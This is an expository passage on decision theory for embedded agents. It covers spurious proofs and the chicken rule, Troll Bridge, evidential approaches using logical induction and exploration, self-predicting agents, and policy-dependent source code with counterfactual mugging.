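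Benson-Tilsen proves that his simple agents, given only the actions and the possible payoffs, are certain to choose well in every environment he considers only if they try the best possible payoff first for every action. A later proof extended the result to a broader class of agents that always reach a decision, and showed that those which always do best in simple environments must play chicken against each of their actions. Neither result covers environments where other agents are also searching for proofs.

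An odd drawback of the rule is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Suppose a friend has run the agent's program and truthfully says that it will take the ten. If the agent adds this to its premises, it can prove that it won't take the five, and so it takes the five. The friend's statement was true of the program as the friend ran it, but using it as an input to the choice made it false. Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

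An agent still needs the rule when it is uncertain about its hardware or surroundings. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Other sources of uncertainty let it assign sensible probabilities, but for silly reasons. An agent that nearly always takes the left path might think that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would probably do something disastrous. It would then avoid the right path because of the imagined damage, whatever the path is like.

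For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the nearest equivalent of the chicken rule is to take any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may raise the action's probability only from zero to an infinitesimal amount.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats the chicken rule. An early version was the example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where arithmetic seemed to become inconsistent if the agent took action 1. In a later version, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as relying on unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

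When the agent chooses by proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10. The agent would then cross only if it had found a proof that crossing yields more. Together the two proofs would imply that the agent doesn't cross, even though it does, so arithmetic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. Thus, if arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

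Staying is a defensible decision for this agent, because it can act only on proofs and cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed seems wrong. In the next version of the problem, this odd belief leads the agent to make a bad choice.

The agent now assigns probabilities, giving zero to anything it can refute. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. If it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero.

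1. Suppose that it is provable that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By line 1, the agent expects −10 from crossing, and it knows that staying pays 0. It therefore isn't crossing for the sake of the expected payoff.
4. The only other reason it could have is that crossing had probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.
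6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10. The agent becomes certain of this and stays.

The chicken rule does not help the agent, because the agent has no proof that it won't cross. Such a proof would have to rule out the chicken rule making the agent cross, which would require the agent to know that its own logic is consistent.

An agent weighing risks should give some small probability to a fault in its logic and accept the risk if the reward is large enough. Here the agent refuses to cross however small the risk is. It would miss a payoff of 10 even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001.

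Experience doesn't reliably help either. Suppose the agent occasionally crosses at random to see what happens, and the troll counts this as another dumb reason. An agent based on logical induction, the simulated market for mathematical statements, might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs can do better, because it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic.

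One commenter considered the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compared this to chess. A player who wants to know what a move leads to should look at the resulting position, without first reasoning "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would play the rest of the game badly". Otherwise a move can look bad merely because the player avoids it. This seems right for methodical players and proof-searching agents, but the argument is about evaluating moves in general, and the troll does punish the agent for its reasons.

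Another objection is that the troll's rule seems tailored to the agent. For example, if the agent crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll must punish that too for the proof to work. Presumably, a troll could be designed to cause problems for any agent. But Troll Bridge is troubling because a circular argument makes the agent certain that crossing would bring the worst result, whatever it believed at the start, which bad luck or bad information alone would not do.

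An agent that chooses by material conditionals is therefore open to spurious proofs unless it uses the chicken rule or something equivalent, in which case it refuses to cross the bridge. Taylor conceded that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that play chicken, and that counterfactual nonrealism probably has to play chicken. A critic of the material conditional hoped that using conditional probabilities would avoid both the spurious proofs and the refusal to cross. One can also decide that Troll Bridge is too hard and accept the loss, which is easier if such trolls are rare.

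### Linear logic and substitute agents

Taylor later modelled the choice between the bills in linear logic, which emphasises the role of formulas as resources (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Linear Logic*, 2006). Using a premise in linear logic generally consumes it, whereas a proof in ordinary logic can use the same premise any number of times. If a dollar buys either a candy bar or a gumball, someone with one dollar can prove that they can have either, but not both.

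Taylor's model starts with a single resource, "Start", and two rules:

- TakeFive turns Start into End and $5.
- TakeTen turns Start into End and $10.

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to as much money as possible. Using TakeTen gives $10, and no proof gives more. Each rule uses up Start, so the logic can't be used to state what happens under both actions at once. But someone constructing a proof can use either rule, and Taylor identifies the agent's options with this choice, even though the agent will take only one of the actions.

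The model represents the agent's program, M, by having each rule also produce a token that records which bill the agent took. Two further rules turn these tokens into facts about M, so an agent that has taken the ten can conclude that M returns "Ten". These facts are ordinary premises and can be used repeatedly. The agent knows that its action will match M's output, but it can use this knowledge only after acting. The model has to assume that M has no fixed deadline, because otherwise the agent could run M up to the deadline and learn its own action before taking it.

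Suppose the agent nevertheless became sure that M returns "Five". Assuming that it takes the ten would then lead to a contradiction, from which it could derive a payoff of $1,000,000. An agent that chooses the action with the highest guaranteed payoff would therefore take the ten, so its belief about M must have been false. Taylor recognised that proof-based agents already had essentially this solution.

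*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the model deserves little credit for avoiding spurious proofs, because they arise only from an attempt to "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if" and almost any other system would avoid them. It also argues that a philosophical argument for the model would be better than a list of attractive properties. Taylor replied that the model was instead meant to show that a formal system can contain real choices for the agent while also treating those choices as the output of a fixed program.

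The model answers the objection that choice and a known program cannot coexist in one consistent theory, at least when the program's output is unavailable until the agent acts. It also removes the need for an endless search through proofs and handles problems with several steps, but it offers no new defence against Troll Bridge. Taylor had earlier preferred policy-dependent source code. Because of the model, Taylor became less worried about counterfactual nonrealism and moved back towards it, though without much confidence.

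Another remedy is for the agent to prove things about a substitute program rather than its own. To evaluate returning "ten", it constructs a substitute that returns "ten" in the present situation and behaves like the original everywhere else, then works out what the environment would pay the substitute. In the five-and-ten problem, one substitute takes the ten and the other takes the five, and a short calculation gives payoffs of 10 and 5. These conditionals don't mention the agent's own output, so they can't become true just because the agent doesn't take the action, and the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

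The proposal came with an example of why the separation matters. A clever professor who imagines slashing his own tyres may reason that he would do so only with an excellent motive, such as needing an excuse to miss some dreadful event, which makes the act look attractive. But he wants to know what would happen if he slashed them now, with no such motive, and the answer is that he would have four flat tyres.

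A commenter pointed out that the substitution is basically the intervention of causal decision theory, and so may fail on the problems that updateless decision theory was meant to solve. The proposal's author accepted one such case. In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent can read the other's program, the second agent might cooperate only if its cooperation is what makes the first cooperate. It will not cooperate with a substitute that always makes the same move, so the first agent finds that defecting has the higher payoff and defects.

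Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar substitution and set it aside. He noted that proofs about other programs would give correct results in his environments, where the payoff depends only on the action. He kept the agent's own program in the conditionals because he wanted to understand agents that use logic to recognise copies of themselves, and the remedy works by discarding the logical connections that make this possible.

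### Judging another agent's choice

Taylor's own main objection to counterfactual nonrealism is that its conditionals don't last. Before it acts, the agent may be able to prove that taking the ten pays 10 and taking the five pays 5, and nothing else about either action. Afterwards it knows that it took the ten, which makes every conditional about taking the five true. An observer with enough computing power could have known this before the agent acted. Two judges with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether an action was good, and the theory has no further fact to settle the disagreement.

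Soares and Fallenstein consider a simple program that always chooses Low from three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone uses the proof-based procedure to find the best action available to this program. The procedure looks for a proof that choosing some action implies getting a value of 3. If it checks Med before High, it finds such a proof for Med, because the program provably doesn't choose Med and anything follows from the false assumption that it does. The procedure therefore recommends Med, which is worth only 2. An agent applying the procedure to itself is protected from this error because it would act on the recommendation, but an outside judge is not.

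A commenter on Taylor's argument denied that this leads to serious relativism, because one of the two judges knows more than the other, and "the agent that knows more is more right". People normally treat disagreements about facts this way. If one person thinks a bridge is safe and another has seen the crack in it, people don't conclude that its safety is relative.

A similar dispute arose in the discussion under *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*. One participant argued that the outside view overrides the agent's own, much as a bank balance overrides the feeling of being rich. On this view, if the agent's action is determined, its belief that the action is still open is false. Taylor answered that whether such a belief is true depends on when and where someone holds it. "I have not yet written this post" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without contradiction.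 The comparison works for what the agent has done or knows, but less clearly for what its program determines, which is the same on both days. Counterfactual nonrealism does not need the claim that the action is still open, because it requires only that the agent not know what its action will be.

The commenter's reply about superior knowledge doesn't solve the problem of judging other agents. The better-informed judge knows which action the program takes, and every conditional the judge proves is true. But the extra knowledge makes the judge worse at comparing the actions, because every conditional about a rejected action is now true. A judge who did not know that the simple program always chooses Low could have worked out that High was best.

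A judge could instead ignore the extra knowledge and ask which action had the highest guaranteed payoff given what the agent could prove. This gives a sensible verdict on the agent that took the five, since it could have proved that taking the ten pays 10. But the verdict now depends on the agent's abilities. If two agents take the same bill in the same situation, one might be at fault and the other blameless because it could not complete the proof. That is acceptable when assessing how well each agent reasoned. Judging which bill was better to take, however, still requires a conditional that remains informative after the choice is known, and according to counterfactual nonrealism there isn't one.

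## Conditional probabilities in place of counterfactuals

A material conditional becomes more likely to be true as its first half becomes less likely, whatever its second half is. Suppose Taylor's robot gives itself a 1% chance of taking Y, and that on learning it had taken Y, it would give itself a 30% chance of getting rich. Read as material conditionals, "if I take Y, I get rich" has a probability of 99.3%, and "if I take Y, I stay poor" has a probability of 99.7%. The conditional probability of getting rich given Y is still 30%, which is far more useful for choosing.

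Evidential decision theory claims that an agent needs only these conditional probabilities. The agent values an action a by

V(a) = the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent takes a, and U(o) is how much the agent values o.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, calls the idea behind this the inferential theory of counterfactuals. He explains in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the agent works out the consequences of an action in the same way as those of new information. An agent with probabilities updates them on the action, and an agent that relies on proofs adds the action to its axioms. Demski therefore counts proof-based decision theory as evidential too.

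The division by zero described earlier comes from the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

P(a) is zero if the agent is certain that it won't take action a. Taylor's robot becomes certain which actions it won't take once it has simulated its own program. In ordinary probability theory it is certain from the start, because every provable statement has probability 1 and the output of a known program is provable.

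### The happy dance problem

Even when no probability is zero, an agent can go wrong by conditioning on a material conditional. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent has a 50% chance of getting $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, but the dance is embarrassing and reduces the total value to $900. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, and 0.1 to getting the money and not dancing.

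Once the agent has the money, the choice is easy, since not dancing gives it $1,000 and dancing gives it $900. But an updateless agent has to choose a policy before it knows whether there is any money. Dancing has no effect on whether the money appears, so a policy of dancing should be worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and a policy of not dancing should be worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

Suppose the agent evaluates the first policy by conditioning on the material conditional "if money, then dance". This rules out only the case where it gets the money and doesn't dance. The remaining probabilities are 0.5 for no money and 0.4 for money with a dance, so the chance of money is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The policy therefore seems to be worth $400. Conditioning on "if money, then no dance" leaves 0.5 for no money and 0.1 for money without a dance, which makes the chance of money about 0.17 and the value about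 $167. The agent plans to dance because refusing seems to make the money less likely.

The error grows if the agent strongly expects to act a certain way. In an invented variant, the agent has only a 1% chance of dancing if the money appears. The probability that the money appears and the agent dances is then 0.005, and conditioning on "if money, then dance" cuts the chance of money from 0.5 to 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01.

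| Chance of dancing if money appears | Apparent value of dancing | Apparent value of not dancing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (original) | $400 | $167 |
| 1% (invented variant) | $9 | $497 |
| Correct values in both cases | $450 | $500 |

The agent in the variant makes the right choice, but only because it already expected to. If it enjoyed dancing, so that getting the money and dancing was worth $1,100, dancing would be the better policy, worth $550 rather than $500. Using the material conditional, the agent would still value dancing at only about $11.

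One repair sets the conditional probability of dancing given money to 1 or 0 and leaves the chance of money unchanged. This gives the correct $450 and $500, so the conditional and its material reading lead to different choices in the original problem. But the repair fails if a predictor supplies the money only to agents that would dance on seeing it, because the policy then affects the chance of money, which the repair holds fixed. Both situations can have the same probabilities for money and dancing, so the agent cannot tell from those probabilities alone which one it faces.

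*The Happy Dance Problem* therefore adds statements about what the agent's program does on each input, including inputs it never receives. "The program dances when it sees money" can be true in a world with no money. In the original problem, conditioning on this statement removes the same share of worlds with money as of worlds without it, so the chance of money stays at 0.5. With a predictor, the statement is correlated with the money, so conditioning on it changes that chance. The post acknowledges that it doesn't explain where the agent's beliefs about these correlations come from.

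One commenter asked why an updateless agent would expect to dance when it would presumably never choose to. The post's author conceded that this was a serious problem with the set-up, but replied that accurate self-knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent certain that it would dance would think that refusing guaranteed no money, and so would dance, while an agent certain that it wouldn't dance would also be right. A designer could select the better of these self-confirming states, but that takes more information than a single probability distribution contains.

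### Logical induction and the action never taken

An agent that knows its own program needs a way to be uncertain about what the program will return. Logical induction, the simulated market for mathematical statements, provides one. Its traders are programs, its contracts pay out if a statement is true, and its prices serve as probabilities. A separate process gradually proves more statements. The prices must not let any trader in a large class make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The agent can therefore assign a reasonable probability to its own output before computing it.

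In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent repeatedly chooses between the five-dollar bill and the ten, using the market's expected payoff given each action. The agent might take the five every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which the market refunds if their condition is false. The trader bets that the agent gets 5 if it takes the five, and much less than 5 if it takes the ten. The agent therefore takes the five. The first bet was accurate and the market refunds the second, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

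This happens because the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. The untested bet plays the same role here as the conditional with a false antecedent does in a spurious proof. A commenter noted that the agent would choose correctly in this example if the market assigned probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its prices logically consistent, because the payoff of taking the ten is easy to prove. But the example represents problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to learn them from experience.

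### Exploring at random

The standard fix is random exploration. The agent takes each action with a small probability ε regardless of the market's prices, and otherwise takes the action that looks best, so no action has a probability of zero. The rich trader also loses money whenever the agent happens to take the ten, so the agent learns to take the ten except on a fraction of occasions no larger than about ε.

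The obvious problem is that an agent making many decisions will eventually explore a disastrous action, such as switching itself off for good. Less obviously, taking an action by chance can have different results from choosing it, for example because choosing may take longer or be easier for others to predict.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* demonstrates this with a predictor that knows no more than the agent and can't tell when the agent will explore. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets a much larger reward for being predicted to take the five. Suppose, with an invented multiplier, that this reward is 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five.

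- If the agent almost always takes the five, that probability is about 0.99. The five pays 5 + 99 = 104, and on the rare occasions when the agent takes the ten it gets 109.
- If the agent almost always takes the ten, the probability is about 0.01. The five pays 6 and the ten pays 11.

Taking the ten always looks better by 5, because a random choice can't affect the prediction. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and gets 11, although a habit of taking the five would have earned it about 104. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate it.

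This is how a causal decision theorist behaves, which is awkward for a repair meant to rescue the evidential approach. Scott Garrabrant explained the connection in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). The commenter Gurkenglas had proposed an infinitesimal chance of exploration, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent would never explore in practice. The agent would look for a proof of how its payoff depended on its probabilities of taking each bill. Suppose it found a spurious proof that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. It would then take the ten with probability ε. The proof would imply an expected payoff of 5 − 5ε, but the true expected payoff would be 5 + 5ε, so the proof's conclusion would be false and Löb's theorem could no longer produce it.

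Garrabrant replied that giving an agent private random bits, and promising that they affect nothing else, amounts to giving it a causal counterfactual. Conditioning on the bits is then much like changing the agent's action from outside. He also constructed a case in which two copies of the agent each choose between a five and a ten, and get nothing if their choices differ. The proposed agent can prove that the copies match, which favours the ten, but a Löbian argument also proves that its twin takes the five, which favours the five. Gurkenglas answered that each copy has its own random bit, so neither can prove with certainty that they match. That answer may save the proposal, but it weakens the logical link between the copies, which evidential reasoning was supposed to use.

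### Exploring at an early stage

An agent can avoid some of this by letting an early, less informed stage of its logical inductor determine when to explore. A predictor that uses a later stage of the inductor can work out when the agent will explore. In the example with invented numbers, exploring the five would then pay 5 + 100 = 105 and exploring the ten would pay only 10, so the agent would learn to take the five.

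The agent's own market also develops, however. By the time the agent acts, the probabilities from the market's later stages reflect whether this is a round for exploring. If it isn't, they put the chance that the agent takes the worse-looking action close to zero, so the conditional probabilities for that action again have a denominator close to zero. The agent could instead use the probabilities from the early stage, which didn't yet reflect whether it would explore. But then it would have to ignore whatever it had learned since, including facts unrelated to exploration.

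Some researchers regard any exploration of this kind as a hack. A gambler trying several slot machines can learn from pulling an unpromising lever and use the result to guide later pulls. An agent facing a single decision has no later pulls to guide, so it explores only to ensure that its conditional probabilities are defined. These critics would prefer to use the agent's natural uncertainty, which exists because the agent hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any of its options. Logical induction represents that kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty lasts until the agent acts.

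Early exploration doesn't make the agent updateless either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent sees a random bit that a powerful predictor can't see. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the five when the bit is 0. An agent that sees 0 has nothing to gain by taking the five, and one that sees 1 can't change what it would have done on seeing 0, so the agent takes the ten every time and misses the reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to its original probabilities and choose the policy of taking the five on 0 and the ten on 1. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, because it has no comparable starting point.

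### Conditional values that are not ratios

Demski's proposal keeps the answers of evidential decision theory but changes how the agent reaches them. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he claims that he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one and that together are sure to lose it money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument. It first describes a scenario in which a causal decision theorist makes a single choice with an expected loss, then extends this to a Dutch book over time.

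A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* raised the case of the agent that avoids a path because of an imagined cosmic ray. People usually cite this case to show that counterfactual and conditional expectations ought to differ. A Dutch book can show that an agent loses money if the two expectations differ, but not that the conditional expectation was sensible.

Demski doesn't accept the inferential theory, because it fails at Troll Bridge. He proposes that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in every real situation, but that the agent shouldn't calculate them from the conditional ones. Suppose both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The argument against crossing starts by assuming a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10, so the agent may still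 cross for a good reason. The argument then fails, no such proof exists, and the two expectations remain equal in reality.

A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations disagree. Demski answers that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as an evidential agent does, and evidential agents don't cross, so nobody should cross. This is reasonable, but passing the test then depends partly on which trolls count as fair.

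Something still has to keep the two expectations equal. Demski first considers a permissive theory that treats counterfactual beliefs as a matter of opinion, much as probability theory lets people start from different probabilities. Its main rule is that if the agent takes an action, the counterfactual about that action must agree with what happened. The agent explores only when the information seems worth what it gives up to get it.

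This agent may never learn the right lesson from repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. Suppose it starts out believing that its choice is unrelated to the contents of the opaque box. It takes only that box as an experiment, finds $10, and concludes that it would have got $11 by also taking the box with $1 in it. It never observes what taking both would have paid, so the belief can persist. A trader who correctly bet that taking both boxes would pay only $1 probably loses money, because the market keeps the bet open and the mistaken majority sets its price.

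Conditional bets would help here, because the market refunds the trader when the agent doesn't take both boxes. But such a bet usually combines a bet on "the agent crosses and gets 10" with a second bet that cancels the loss if the agent stays. If crossing provably gets −10, the first bet becomes worthless, and so does the whole contract. Demski therefore wants conditional bets to be basic contracts with their own prices. They would pay out or lose only if the agent took the action, and a proof about the action wouldn't automatically fix their price.

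Other philosophers have treated conditional probability as basic so that it can have a value when P(a) is zero, but they generally keep the ratio wherever it is defined. Demski goes further and lets the price differ from the ratio even when P(a) is positive. The market cancels these bets if the agent doesn't take the action, so they still give no usable value to an action with probability zero, which was the original difficulty. Demski thinks the agent would probably still need the chicken rule.

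The proposal also doesn't let the agent see the results of actions it doesn't take. The refund that protects a trader with a true belief about taking both boxes would also protect the trader who made the ten-dollar bill look bad. Demski suggests a human supervisor could sometimes correct the agent's expectations about actions it rejected. This would supply the missing evidence, but only for cases the supervisor understands.

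Whether the resulting values are still evidential is debatable. They lead to the same actions as evidential decision theory in nearly all real cases, and experience is supposed to make them match conditional probabilities. But proofs don't affect them the way they affect conditional probabilities, so Demski doesn't regard them as truly evidential. They are better described as counterfactual beliefs with evidential constraints. The agent doesn't have to derive anything from a false statement about its program, so the proposal avoids the explosion that affected Taylor's robot. However, Demski acknowledged not having built a working version.

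### Agents that predict their own actions

A more developed evidential theory appeared in 2025. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that predicts its own actions together with its observations. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which covers both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings, including any other agents. When the agent takes an action a after a history h, it changes the weight w of each universe λ by the rule

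w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability that the universe gives to the action and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average over all universes. Universes that made the action likely gain weight, and the agent uses the new weights to predict what it will observe next. An action can therefore be evidence about another agent without having any effect on it.

The denominator is again the probability of the agent's own action. Meulemans and colleagues keep it above zero by assuming a "grain of uncertainty": the agent gives some probability to every possible history. It is enough for the agent to give some probability to one universe where everything happens at random. The assumption ensures that the conditional probability is defined without requiring the agent to explore, but it doesn't ensure that the probability is a good guide to action.

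An invented example shows the difference, using the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator). The agent considers three universes: both players always cooperate (weight 0.45), both always defect (0.45), and both act at random (0.1). If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.475/0.5 = 0.95, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.9. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.05, so defecting has an expected payoff of 1.1. The agent therefore cooperates, and its twin does the same.

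That round rules out the universe where both always defect. If the agent looks one round ahead, cooperating is now worth about 1.97. The agent can defect only in the random universe, where the other player cooperates half the time, so defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the agent defects. Like the agent with the imagined cosmic ray, it has inferred from an action it had not yet taken that it is in a world where its twin no longer resembles it.

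The agent in this example has too few hypotheses. The main results of Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the agent gives some weight to the universe it is in. Its predictions about itself and others then converge to the truth. This condition is hard to meet, because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses and their weights. Adding the missing universe to the hypotheses can change what the agent does and so make a different universe the true one.

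Meulemans and colleagues solve this for idealised agents by building a class of hypotheses that includes agents reasoning with the same class. One method uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The other uses a new predictor, which they prove to exist, that can reason about programs using the same predictor. The class includes every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out treating its own choices as evidence about other agents.

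An agent's evidential behaviour comes from the link between its beliefs about its own policy and its beliefs about the environment, not just from predicting its own actions. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, keeps these beliefs separate, so it learns nothing new about other agents from its own actions. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), one way of defining Self-AIXI's values makes it a one-step causal decision theorist.

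The agents of Meulemans and colleagues come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" in a repeated game, given a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices, and its observations don't contradict those beliefs. Such an equilibrium allows copies to cooperate, which standard game theory rules out in a single prisoner's dilemma. Under further conditions, the agents also approach an equilibrium based on the real similarities between them.

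In more general environments, where agents may not see everything or know how rewards arise, the guarantee covers only subjective equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian agents in such environments can be certain that any departure from their usual behaviour would be catastrophic, so they never depart from it and never find out that they are wrong. The guarantee for self-predicting agents doesn't rule out the same mistake, because it requires their beliefs to be accurate only about the actions they take.

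## Supposing that the agent has different source code

Under counterfactual nonrealism, Taylor's robot has no answer when it later asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. Taylor's second proposal, policy-dependent source code, gives it one. Because a program implements only one policy, a robot that had taken Y would have been running a different program, which Taylor calls B, and would have read "B" when it looked up its source code.

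This world is possible because the robot in it doesn't run A. Taylor concludes that the original puzzle contained a mistake. The robot tried to work out what would have happened if it had read "A" and then taken Y, but it overlooked that a different policy would have changed what it read.

### What the robot would have read

An invented example shows the extent of this dependence. Suppose the robot can find out only whether its program is A, and the answer is always correct. Suppose also that A is the only program that takes X whichever answer it gets. The robot then has four possible policies.

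| If it reads "A" | If it reads "other" | What it actually reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | "A" | X |
| X | Y | "other" | Y |
| Y | X | "other" | X |
| Y | Y | "other" | Y |

The robot never reads "A" and takes Y in any row, so the impossible world never comes up. The robot looks at the second and fourth rows to find out what Y is worth. The first two rows differ only in what the robot would do on reading "other", and this difference changes what it reads, even though the robot in the first row never reads "other".

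The proposal therefore gives up what Taylor calls linear interactive causality, the assumption that what an agent has seen by a given moment depends only on what it did before then. Standard models of an agent in an environment make this assumption, so an action in them can affect later states and observations but not earlier ones. In the table, the robot reads its program before it acts, yet what it reads varies with the policy that will determine the action. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time, because the program existed before both the reading and the action. Taylor accepts that decisions are harder to analyse without the assumption, and suggests looking for simpler kinds of environment where some of it can be kept.

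One commenter pointed out that something might interfere with what the robot sees. A robot running B could then read "A" and take Y without contradiction, because the reading would be false.

Taylor also expects the proposal to remove the need for the chicken rule. A robot that supposes it takes Y also supposes that it isn't running A, so a proof that A returns X can't lead to a spurious conclusion about Y. It is less clear whether the proposal handles Troll Bridge. If the agent imagines crossing by adding a special case to its program, a troll might well count that as a dumb reason to cross, and Taylor concedes that many ways of specifying the other program have this weakness.

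### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that varies its whole policy is close to an updateless one, and Taylor thinks updateless decision theory naturally accompanies this proposal. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a problem where being updateless matters. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for the $100. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

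An agent that takes the tails as given compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An agent that compares policies gets a different answer:

- Paying on tails is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refusing on tails is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

Taylor proposes that supposing the agent refuses means supposing that it runs a program that refuses. Omega would have examined that program, so the supposition also changes what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. An agent that considers only tails ignores this effect of its program.

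Supposing different source code does not by itself lead an agent to pay. The robot can't hold its reading of "A" fixed while it varies its policy, because that would bring the contradiction back. But the coin lands the same way under every policy, so an agent could hold the tails fixed, suppose that it runs a different program, and still refuse to pay. When Demski discussed the proposal with Taylor, he considered an agent that updates in this way and wondered whether supposing different source code would then solve anything. Taylor had in mind an agent that is updateless about everything it observes.

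The main argument for taking that step is consistency over time. Before the toss, any agent that knew about the game would want to be one that pays. Nesov notes that it could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but in his problem the agent hears about the game too late to do so. According to Taylor, an agent using timeless decision theory changes its mind once it sees the coin. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* states that agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, that agents using updateless decision theory pay, and that timeless decision theory's answer is undefined.

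A commenter proposed a symmetric version of the problem that gives another argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that always refuses gains nothing. This is a better argument than Nesov's original problem offers, because the payer comes out ahead in the actual world, whereas there an agent that sees tails and pays loses $100.

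The updateless answer also depends on what the agent believed before it met anyone. A commenter on Nesov's problem invented a second being that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent initially expects to meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise, then with Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent still uses its original value of p after it meets Omega.

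Schwarz rejects this kind of reasoning about blackmail. If someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, he thinks they should obviously pay, because by then they can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* explains the disagreement by arguing that when predictors forecast what an agent would do in situations that may never arise, decision theory starts to become game theory, and a good strategy can look irrational in the unusual case where it loses.

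### Smaller changes to the agent

Taylor's proposal doesn't specify what B is. One commenter suggested, as a simpler solution, that in the world where the robot takes Y, its program is A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one form of policy-dependent source code, the form that changes the program least.

The commenter took the idea from causal probabilistic programming, where a program with random steps serves as a model of how events come about. According to *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), such programs answer counterfactual questions by combining conditioning, which brings in what actually happened, with an intervention, which changes something. Witty, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, make the intervention an edit to source code. One program generates the code of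 a causal model, and another edits that code to represent the intervention. *MultiVerse* (2019) describes a language by Tavares and colleagues, Omega_C, designed for counterfactual questions of this sort. (It has nothing to do with the predictor Omega.)

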